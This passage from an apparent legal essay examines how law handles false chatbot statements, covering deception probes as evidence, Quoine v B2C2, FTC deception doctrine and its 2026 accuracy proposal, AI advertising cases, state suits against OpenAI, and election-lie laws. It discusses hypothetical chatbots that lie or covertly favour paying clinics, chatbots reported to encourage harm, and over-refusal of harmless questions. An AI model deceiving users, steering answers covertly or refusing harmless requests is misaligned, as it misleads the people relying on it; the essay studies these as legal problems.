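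If other evidence shows that one answer in ten of this kind is deceptive, the same flag from the probe is right about 91 percent of the time. That would meet the ordinary civil standard and perhaps the clear and convincing standard, but hardly the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The other evidence might come from an experiment in which the chatbot changes its answer about the surgeon once the clinic stops rewarding it for bookings. A probe is therefore most useful as support for an experiment on the same model.

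The probe's 1 percent false-alarm rate came from ordinary conversations, and the rate might be much higher on role-play or on accusations about real people. The expert would also need the exact version of the model, with the instructions it had that day, and a company may have replaced both. Courts can order companies to preserve documents, and the surgeon's lawyer should ask for an order that covers the model too.

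Even perfect proof would concern only the model's state of mind. To win a claim that depends on intent, the surgeon would still have to connect that proof to a defendant, most plausibly by showing that the company had seen such results and carried on. Companies now create these records themselves. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post, reports that xAI set itself a limit of 50 percent dishonesty on MASK and within a week announced a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

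### The programmer's state of mind

One way around the problem is to examine the programmer's state of mind. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which Ashton summarises. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for when the algorithm had no market data. Nine months later, a fault on Quoine's side emptied the market, and the algorithm used the fallback price, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software treated this price as genuine and closed other customers' positions at it. Quoine then cancelled the trades.

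Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the other side was mistaken. But no human at B2C2 was thinking about the trades when they happened. Because the algorithms were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, the court looked to the programmer's knowledge. It asked whether the programmer had realised that anyone accepting the fallback price would be doing so by mistake, and had designed the program to exploit this. Quoine lost because it could not prove this. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the law "must be adapted" to algorithms, and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the prices.

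This approach works when a clinic writes the lie into its chatbot's instructions, but it does little for the surgeon if nobody did. B2C2's programmer chose the price, whereas a language model's developers choose training data and rewards, not the sentence about her. The difference would remain even if the chatbot were deterministic, because a developer could make it always give the same answer to the same question and still not know what it would write about her. Ashton cites a commentator who thinks that for systems that learn, courts may instead adapt the law of agency and treat the AI as the programmer's agent. The court would then have to decide what the agent knew, which is the original question.

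### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, propose judging an AI program's conduct by objective standards instead of its state of mind, and holding the people who design, deploy and use it responsible. They accept that today's AI programs lack intentions as humans have them, and worry that laws based on intent could therefore give immunity to people who use AI in place of employees. Under their proposal, a court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did.

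They also argue that the reasons for requiring proof of a guilty mind do not apply to software. The actual malice rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program can't fear being sued. They compare a defamatory chatbot to a defective product rather than to a careless journalist. This argument doesn't depend on what models can know, so the experiments on belief and deception don't refute it, even if they are right. The point about fear is weaker than it looks, because the company behind the program can fear lawsuits and may make its chatbot refuse harmless questions, as defenders of Section 230 immunity warn.

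The change would greatly help the surgeon, because she could rely on the company's failure to check the register instead of having to find an employee who doubted the sentence. Evans and colleagues' idea of negligent falsehood is a related standard.

The main objection to an objective standard is that it doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. One chatbot might guess wrong about a practitioner's licence, while another reads the register and contradicts it to win a booking. Both give the patient the same false statement, but they need different remedies. Access to the register would probably fix the first chatbot, but the second already has access. The second will also speak falsely whenever that helps win a booking, so a low average error rate is less reassuring. Criminal law and punitive damages rest on the same distinction, since most people think someone who lies deserves worse than someone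 who makes a mistake.

Ayres and Balkin offer a partial answer. People can still be punished for their own lies, so a clinic that orders the deception still commits fraud. Reasonable care could also include testing for deception, and some precautions take little effort. Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest raised one small model's score by 12 percentage points. But a court that asks only whether the company took care has no reason to find out which kind of falsehood is involved, which people would need to know to fix the problem.

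A court could use the two approaches to answer different questions. It could apply the objective standard to decide whether the company must compensate the surgeon, so she would not have to argue about what the model knew. It could then consider evidence that the model's answers changed with its rewards, and that the company knew this, when deciding whether to add punitive damages or order retraining. A weak probe or a dubious confession would do less harm at that stage, because the surgeon's compensation would no longer depend on it.

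## Consumer law, which punishes deception without intent

Consumer law already uses an objective standard like the one Ayres and Balkin propose for AI. If a clinic's advertisement misleads patients, a regulator can usually get an order against the clinic without proving that anyone there meant to deceive or was careless. That makes consumer law the easiest of the five bodies of law to use against an AI company. But it mainly covers what businesses tell people in order to sell things, and much of what a chatbot says isn't meant to sell anything.

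### The FTC's test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but doesn't define deception. The FTC (1983) supplied a definition in a letter to Congress, over the dissent of two commissioners. Fair (2019) notes that a federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft, Inc. v. FTC* (1992). Under this definition, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is material and is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.

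"Likely" means that the FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. The representation can also be implied. A Listerine label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" right before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that buyers would think the mouthwash prevented colds. Silence can also be deceptive if the circumstances give it a meaning. A dealer who sells a nearly new used car at close to list price may have to disclose previous use that reduced the car's value, since buyers will otherwise assume there was none.

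The requirement of reasonableness protects sellers from liability for absurd readings, such as the belief, in the FTC's example, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. An advertisement for a cancer cure must not mislead people who are dying and badly want to believe it, and a chatbot for patients awaiting surgery would presumably face a similar test.

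A claim is material if it is likely to affect consumers' choices or behavior regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health, safety or cost are material. It treats injury and materiality as the same thing, so unlike a victim suing for deceit, it does not have to calculate anyone's losses.

The FTC usually determines what an advertisement means by reading it, but sometimes it needs evidence of how customers understand it. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that customers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

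### Net impression

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, not sentence by sentence. In *Kraft*, the company had advertised that it made each slice of its processed cheese from five ounces of milk, in a campaign about children's need for calcium. The statement was true, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium, and parents would naturally think that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. The appeals court upheld the FTC's order and agreed that the agency could find this implied claim without a survey. A witness who made such a literally true but misleading statement under oath could have relied on *Bronston* as a defense to perjury.

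The same approach limits the effect of disclaimers. According to the 1983 letter, accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message either. If a website promises "the facts about your surgeon" at the top of the page, a grey line at the bottom saying that AI can make mistakes would give it little protection.

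### Why intent doesn't matter

None of the elements refers to the seller's state of mind. The 1983 letter mentions intent only where it helps the FTC. For example, if a seller meant to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that it was reasonable for consumers to take that message.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent because its basic remedy is an order to stop, and buyers need that protection just as much if the seller made an honest mistake. Fault matters when the FTC seeks money. To obtain refunds in court after an administrative case, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. To obtain fines for breaking one of its rules, it must show that the seller had actual knowledge or that the circumstances fairly imply it.

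### Versions of the rule elsewhere

Competitors who sue under the Lanham Act do not have to prove intent either, although if the advertisement is literally true they usually need a survey to show that it misled people. In *Time Warner Cable v. DirecTV* (2007), a federal appeals court recognised an exception. William Shatner, playing his *Star Trek* character, told people with new big-screen televisions that "settling for cable would be illogical". In an advertisement about picture quality, the line could only mean that cable's picture was worse, though he never said so. Cable's high-definition picture was just as good, so the court treated the advertisement as literally false by necessary implication, and Time Warner did not need a survey. Some courts also drop the survey requirement if the advertiser set out to deceive.

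Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits anyone, "in trade or commerce", from engaging in conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead. An honest mistake can break this law, and the person who sues need not be a consumer. In 2013, the High Court of Australia ruled against TPG, an internet company that advertised broadband for $29.99 a month in large type and disclosed in much smaller type that customers also had to rent a phone line for another $30 a month. The court thought most people would absorb only the dominant message.

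On its wording, section 18 could let the surgeon sue the operator of a hospital-comparison website for the business she lost, without proving fault. The operator could cite the same court's ruling, earlier in 2013, that Google did not mislead anyone by displaying advertisers' false links, because users would understand that the claims were the advertisers' own. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that composes its own sentences, as Google found in Munich. Section 19, which exempts businesses that provide information, may be a better defence, but its main purpose is to protect the news media, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company could use it.

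The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits false information and accurate information whose overall presentation deceives the average consumer. The information must be likely to change a decision about a transaction, such as whether to buy or cancel. In a case decided in 2013, the Austrian agency Team4 Travel had stated in its brochure that nobody else could offer rooms at certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised the agency this exclusivity in their contracts and then broke the promise. The EU's Court of Justice held that the brochure was misleading even if the agency had taken proper care.

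In 2015 the court went further. UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had told one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, so he cancelled too late and owed more money. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer was enough. It did not matter whether UPC had made the error on purpose, nor did it matter that the customer could have found the right date himself.

This suits customer-service chatbots well. If an airline's chatbot in Europe gave the advice that Air Canada's gave Jake Moffatt, a regulator would not have to prove carelessness, and a link to the correct page would probably not excuse the airline. The directive is harder to apply to a general chatbot's answer about the surgeon, because the practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and the company behind the chatbot doesn't sell operations.

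### What companies say about their AI

Most American cases have concerned advertising for AI products. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists exaggerated performance claims among the FTC's main concerns. These cases are comparatively simple, because a person wrote the claim and the company published it to make sales.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company claimed that customers could use the service to sue for assault without a lawyer, and that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had hired no lawyers to review it. The final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It does not require the company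 to improve the service, but it bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the developer had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text put its accuracy at 53 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. A company that advertises an accuracy rate implies that the rate applies to the customer's own use.

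Texas used its consumer-protection law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general concluded was probably inaccurate. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure, or to have an independent auditor check the figure, and to warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

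Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have had to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, as claimed. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe", which is why the duty to publish the definition matters.

The largest cases are still at an early stage. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

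On this theory, OpenAI's claims about safety are the deception, and the conversations are evidence that those claims were untrue. The states therefore don't have to show that a particular answer was false or that anyone at OpenAI knew about it. They still have to establish what impression of safety OpenAI gave, and they can't show how common terrible conversations are from a handful of examples alone.

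OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Such evidence helped it against Mark Walters, who had to prove negligence, but it should help less against a deception claim. Some parents may have taken "safe" to mean that ChatGPT would never help a child plan a suicide. If ChatGPT ever did so, those parents had a false impression, even if every other chatbot was worse. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if it had told parents only that it had added protections and that they sometimes fail.

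### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement, approved 2-0, on AI systems' answers themselves. The statement originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The order directed the FTC to explain how section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

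The FTC's argument starts from what users expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the premise that companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives", within the limits of technology and resources. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes that the statement cites the companies' own marketing as evidence. The statement also cites a figure that people skip fact-checking 90 percent of the time, which PPC Land (2026) traces to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic.

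A company that secretly steers its system towards some other objective may therefore deceive its users. The test, quoted in ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), is whether the company designed the system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Hallucinations that result from the technology's limits are not a violation, but misrepresenting how often they occur may be. The statement also makes exceptions for cybersecurity and for measures against speech the First Amendment does not protect.

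The company can avoid liability by telling users what other purposes the system serves. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints a passage that requires a company to make clear that it is pursuing objectives other than those its users asked for or would expect. A notice may not be enough if it is "buried in terms of service" or if it is given only once and later marketing obscures it.

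Finally, the FTC says that complying with a state law does not excuse hidden steering, and that federal law impliedly overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Its main target is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version imposed duties to avoid output that could have a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended that. Colorado has since revised the law, but the FTC objects that the new version may still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, which may pressure the companies to alter their models' answers.

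The test includes the word "intentionally", even though the law has no intent requirement, because the implied claim is about the company's own aims and is false only if the company has different aims. *Omnicare* treated "we believe" similarly. The FTC would therefore need evidence of what the company was trying to do, such as its training instructions or the rewards it used.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not law. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. On 31 August 2026, a month after the comment period closed, the Federal Register still listed this one as a proposal with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

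### The case for the proposal

The theory works best on an example unrelated to ideology. Suppose a hospital-comparison website instructs its chatbot to favour clinics that pay the website. A patient asks who has the best results for her operation. The chatbot recommends a competent surgeon at a paying clinic, describes his record accurately, and leaves out a better surgeon across town. Every sentence is true, so a literal-truth rule would allow the answer, and a better model would not fix the problem. The 1983 test easily covers this case because the website has hidden something any patient would want to know.

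Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, accepts in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from those users reasonably expect.

Supporters can also point out that users can't easily detect steering themselves. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots and 60 percent said they read AI summaries in search results. People clicked on the sources in those summaries only 1 percent of the time.

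FDD wants the FTC to go much further and require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. A developer whose training data contains a lot of Russian state media may not know how that media affects an answer, and has not chosen to serve Russia's objectives. The developer would be liable for failing to trace the influence, even though it hid no purpose of its own.

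### Objections and replies

Groups with very different politics sent comments, including EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026). Many of the critics' arguments concern the first step, the claim about what users expect.

**The expectation needs proof.** Sayyed objects that the FTC has to find a representation in each case and can't assume one. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal doesn't identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that the big AI companies promise much less than the FTC supposes. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm answers independently.

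The FTC has a good answer to ICLE. A warning about mistakes does not disclose hidden aims. A patient who reads that a chatbot sometimes gets things wrong will still assume that the errors are accidental, not paid for by a clinic. The FTC also doesn't need an actual victim, as even the media-policy group Free Press (2026) acknowledges in its comment. Sayyed's point is harder to answer. The FTC dropped its case about the Alaskan souvenirs for lack of evidence about what customers assumed, and people's assumptions about chatbots are surely less settled than their assumptions about souvenirs. The 90 percent figure does not provide such evidence, because it concerns what people do with answers. Researchers could look for it by asking people in a survey what they think the company is aiming for.

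**There is no unsteered model.** ZwillGen, a law firm, argues that a language model has no natural state of accuracy for a developer to depart from. Developers have to train a model to be accurate, and training it to admit uncertainty makes it less willing to answer. Some questions also have no best answer. When ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, all three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's third choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), written with EFF, also disputes the idea that models have an unaltered baseline.

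This is a serious problem for a general rule against "worse" output, but a less serious one if the FTC looks for a particular hidden influence. In the hospital example, a tester could give the chatbot two clinics with identical records, tell it that the first one pays the website, and then tell it that the second one does instead. If the chatbot recommends whichever clinic pays, the tester has found the steering without having to define a neutral model or a perfect answer. There is no equivalent test for the list of influential Americans, and the FTC would do better to leave such questions alone.

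**Correcting bias can improve accuracy.** In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the FTC's claim that attempts to remove bias make AI systems less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which worked well on white men and worse on women and people with darker skin until developers improved the training data. In a 2025 post, the FTC had itself faulted a company for not monitoring how often its facial recognition produced false matches.

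The FTC could reply that some corrections do reduce accuracy. A model that depicts a historical army as more diverse than it was gives a wrong answer, whatever the motive. Other corrections may improve accuracy, so each one has to be tested. The proposal would be more defensible if it treated bias correction like any other design choice instead of making it the main example of distortion.

Competition punishes distortion when users can see it. ICLE notes that Google quickly revised its chatbot after public criticism of ideologically charged false output, and that dissatisfied users can switch to another service. But a patient who gets a polite recommendation for the second-best surgeon has no reason to complain, and may never learn that there was a better one.

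**One objection is that the FTC would police speech.** Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, points out that the FTC's power over deception has long applied to commercial speech, and says the FTC's draft doesn't explain how that power could extend to a model's output. The ACLU (2026) regards some design choices as editorial decisions. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment. That reply is convincing if the case concerns a hidden payment, but much less so if it concerns a developer's view of history. Consumer law can't settle how far the Constitution protects AI output as speech.

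EFF and its partners also warn of jawboning, in which officials informally pressure companies to change what they say. A company might make its chatbot more agreeable to the current administration just to avoid an investigation. The FTC would have to win in court, but that protects companies only partly, because few want to fight a case for years to prove they were right. It would help more if the FTC limited the final statement to undisclosed payments and false advertisements of neutrality.

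**State laws don't force anyone to deceive.** The proposal's claim about preemption is its weakest. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. Sayyed points out that the proposal contradicts itself, because if disclosure can cure the deception, a company can adjust its model as Colorado requires, tell users, and comply with both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could still argue that such laws are an obstacle to federal policy, because they push companies into changes that are hard to describe fully to users. But that would have to be true of the particular law, and a company could at least say that its model follows anti-discrimination rules.

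### Accuracy or disclosure

Despite its title, the proposal would not require AI systems to be accurate. The table shows how the proposal and the FTC's ordinary advertising rules would apply to four versions of the hospital website's chatbot.

| The chatbot's aim | Wrong answers about surgeons | What the website tells patients | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer correctly | 10 in 100 | Nothing specific about accuracy | Probably no violation |
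| To answer correctly | 10 in 100 | "99 percent accurate" | Deceptive advertising |
| To favour paying clinics | 1 in 100 | Nothing about the payments | Deceptive under the proposal |
| To favour paying clinics | 1 in 100 | A prominent notice beside each recommendation | Probably no violation |

The chatbot in the first row makes ten times as many errors as the one in the third, but only the third breaks the rule. In Evans and colleagues' terms, the proposal requires honesty rather than truthfulness, specifically the company's honesty about its own aims.

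A duty to disclose can still affect how companies behave. Few websites would want to print "we favour clinics that pay us" next to every recommendation, so many would probably stop accepting the payments. But a company might say only that its chatbot "balances accuracy with safety, legal requirements and our values", which could cover almost any behaviour and is too vague to inform patients. Under the 1983 test, such a disclosure should fail if patients still believe they are getting the best recommendation available, but the FTC would have to show that they do.

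Consumer law comes close to requiring accuracy in one case, when a product is offered for a specific purpose. Under the 1983 letter, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. If the website offers its chatbot specifically for checking surgeons' licences, and half of the chatbot's accusations are false, patients have not received what the website implicitly promised, even if the website never stated an accuracy rate and had no hidden aim. A general assistant comes with a much weaker implied promise, which its developer can weaken further by advertising less.

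## Election-lie laws and the protection of false speech

In the United States, a law requiring AI systems to be truthful would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Judges have struck down several state laws against campaign lies under that amendment. The precedent they now start from is United States v. Alvarez, which concerned a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor.

### A lie about a medal

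In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water board in California, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false, and he seems to have made them to gain respect, not money or a job. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal, with up to a year in prison for a lie about the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but reserved the right to challenge the act, and in 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three, without a majority opinion.

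Justice Kennedy wrote for four justices. The government had quoted earlier decisions to show that false statements have no constitutional value. Kennedy answered that those decisions all involved some further harm that the law recognises, such as a damaged reputation. Outside a few traditional categories, including fraud, defamation and incitement, a law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and prove that it has no less restrictive way to serve it.

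Kennedy accepted that the medal's integrity matters, but the government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's opinion of the medal. He wrote, "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." The press and people online had already ridiculed Alvarez, and a public database of recipients could expose other impostors without sending anyone to prison.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, voted the same way but used a less strict test, intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a court weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it does, and considers whether a narrower law would work nearly as well. Breyer thought the test suited laws against false statements about easily verifiable facts, but not those about religion, history or the social sciences. The act still failed because it covered boasts in bars and at family dinners, and a prosecutor could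 have used it selectively, for example against a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero.

Justice Alito's dissent, written for three justices, presented stronger evidence of harm than Kennedy acknowledged. Of 49 people who told a Library of Congress history project that they held the Medal of Honor, 24 did not. The Department of Defense had also said that it could build a database only of certain top honours awarded since 2001. But Alito agreed that laws against false statements about history, science or other public questions would be dangerous, because "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". No justice disagreed with him on that point, which matters more for a general AI law than the vote on the medal law does.

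Laws against perjury, fraud and lying to federal agencies remain valid under *Alvarez* because they target more than falsity. Perjury can lead a court to the wrong judgment, a lie to a federal agency can disrupt its work, and fraud takes people's money. Justice Breyer added that such laws nearly always have limits, such as materiality or proof of likely harm, which the Stolen Valor Act lacked. After the Court struck down that Act, Congress passed a new version in 2013 that punishes only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

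### Campaign lies

Judges are more suspicious of laws against campaign lies than of laws against lies like Alvarez's claim to have received the Medal of Honor, even though a lie that wins an election does far more harm. The officials who enforce laws against campaign lies may have a stake in the election's result.

The Washington Supreme Court decided *Rickert v. State, Public Disclosure Com'n* in 2007, five years before *Alvarez*. Marilou Rickert had run against state senator Tim Sheldon, and her brochure said that he had "voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged". State law prohibited sponsors of political advertising from making false statements of material fact about a candidate with actual malice. A state commission found that the facility was a youth camp, not one for the developmentally challenged, and that Sheldon had not voted to close it. It fined Rickert $1,000.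 Sheldon had already won the election with about 79 percent of the vote.

Five of the nine judges struck the law down. Four of them thought that no government agency should decide what is true in a political debate. They also objected that the law did not require a statement to damage anyone's reputation and that it left candidates free to lie about themselves. The governor appointed the commission's members, so when a governor ran for re-election, those appointees could have judged the opponents' leaflets. The chief justice cast the fifth vote for a narrower reason, which was that the law covered statements that were not defamatory.

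In the Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014), two groups that campaigned against school-funding measures challenged a Minnesota law that made it a crime to spread false campaign material about the effect of a ballot question, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Anyone could file a complaint with a state office, where a panel of three administrative judges could impose a penalty of up to $5,000. A county attorney could then prosecute.

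Minnesota argued that Breyer's milder test applied. The Eighth Circuit instead applied strict scrutiny, because *Alvarez* had not involved political speech, and held that the law failed. The state could not show that it needed the law when the groups' opponents were free to answer them. The complaint procedure also invited abuse, since a political rival could force a group to deal with lawyers in the last weeks of a campaign even if the group had told the truth.

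In 2010 an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, planned a billboard in Ohio accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had supported the Affordable Care Act. Ohio law prohibited knowingly or recklessly making false statements about a candidate. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, a panel found probable cause, and the billboard's owner refused to put up the advertisement. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never decided whether the claim was false.

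The U.S. Supreme Court let Susan B. Anthony List sue in 2014, and the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's election-lie law in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). The law provided no way to dismiss frivolous complaints early and did not guarantee a decision before election day. It also covered immaterial falsehoods and could apply to companies that merely displayed someone else's message.

All three states had borrowed the demanding mental-state requirement that the Supreme Court applies to libel suits by public officials, but their laws were still struck down. Someone still had to decide whether a health law "funds" abortion, and an accusation of lying could do damage before that decision. Adding "knowingly" to an AI truthfulness law would therefore solve only part of its constitutional problem.

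### False voting dates and places

A law against lying about the date of an election is much easier to defend than one that requires officials to judge political arguments. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write 50,000 text messages telling a rival's supporters that the election is on Wednesday, when it is on Tuesday. Officials can prove the message false by checking the official record. The harm is also specific, because anyone who waits until Wednesday loses their vote, and a correction that day comes too late to restore it.

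In a footnote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on that footnote in *Defendant Ellisons Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023). A prosecution over such messages can still fail for reasons other than free speech. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A trial judge rejected his free-speech defence and a jury convicted him of conspiracy, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he had agreed with anyone else to do it.

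These laws need careful wording. The Eighth Circuit quotes a Minnesota statute that applies within 60 days of an election to anyone who spreads information they know to be materially false, intending to stop another person from voting. It covers information about voting dates and places and about who is eligible to vote. The Minnesota Voters Alliance believes that, under the state constitution, felons still serving their sentences have no right to vote, and it wanted to say so.

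The trial judge dismissed the group's challenge. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the judge reasoned that people who believe a claim can't be making it knowing that it is false. But a county attorney's office had called the group's claims "verifiably false statements of Minnesota law, as Plaintiffs well know", according to Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Law Prohibiting Election Disinformation and Voter Intimidation Upheld by Federal Judge*. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal. According to Law.co, the court held that the group could sue because it faced an imminent threat of prosecution and the cost of defending a counterclaim.

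A dispute over what a constitution means is much more like the Ohio billboard than a false election date. The safest law would cover only false statements about facts that an election office has published. But it would do little about ordinary chatbot errors, because when a model simply gets the polling place wrong, no one has the required intent to keep people from voting.

### Countries that keep election-lie laws

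Section 106 of the United Kingdom's Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result. Speakers have a defence if they prove that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it. This is a much lower standard of fault than American courts require.

In the 2010 general election, the Labour minister Phil Woolas held his seat by 103 votes over the Liberal Democrat Elwyn Watkins. His leaflets had claimed that Watkins was courting extremists who advocated violence. Watkins challenged the result, and two High Court judges sitting as an election court found that Woolas had no reasonable grounds for the claim and did not believe it. They declared the election void, and Woolas lost the right to sit in the House of Commons for three years. On review, other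 judges upheld that outcome but set aside the finding about his claim that Watkins had broken a promise to live in the constituency. They treated that claim as an attack on Watkins's political conduct, which section 106 doesn't cover.

If the surgeon stood for Parliament and an opponent's leaflet repeated the chatbot's statement about her licence, section 106 would probably apply. The opponent might sincerely believe the statement, but it would be hard to call that belief reasonable because anyone could have checked the medical register in a minute.

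South Australia's Electoral Act 1985 applies only to electoral advertisements, but it covers political claims as well as personal ones, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. An advertisement breaks the law if it presents as fact a claim that is materially inaccurate and misleading. People have a defence if they had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it was misleading. The electoral commissioner can ask an advertiser to withdraw the claim and publish a correction, and a court can order both. This allows a remedy during the campaign, whereas voters in Woolas's case waited six months for one.

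The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in 1995. Australia's constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only an implied freedom of political communication that parliaments may restrict in proportionate ways. One drawback of the system is that the official who runs the election also has to judge the parties' claims. Australia's national electoral commission has resisted taking on that role for fear of seeming partisan.

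In November 2025 the Welsh government introduced a bill providing for a ban on false or misleading statements of fact made to influence elections to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The bill left the details of the offence to later legislation, which would not be in place for the May 2026 election. Those details will matter because the word "misleading" would cover half-truths, which are common in campaigns and hard to define in a criminal law.

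### Deepfake election laws

Several American states have tried prohibiting realistic fake recordings of candidates instead of false claims in general. In principle, this makes falsity easier to prove, because experts can often establish whether a candidate spoke the words in a video, even when people disagree about whether the words are fair.

California passed two election-lie laws in 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI-generated parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, challenged both. Others joined him, including X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. One law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Judge John Mendez ruled against it in August 2025. Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban* reports that he based the decision on Section 230 and did not rule on the First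 Amendment claims. Legal Newsline notes that the decision covered only X and Rumble.

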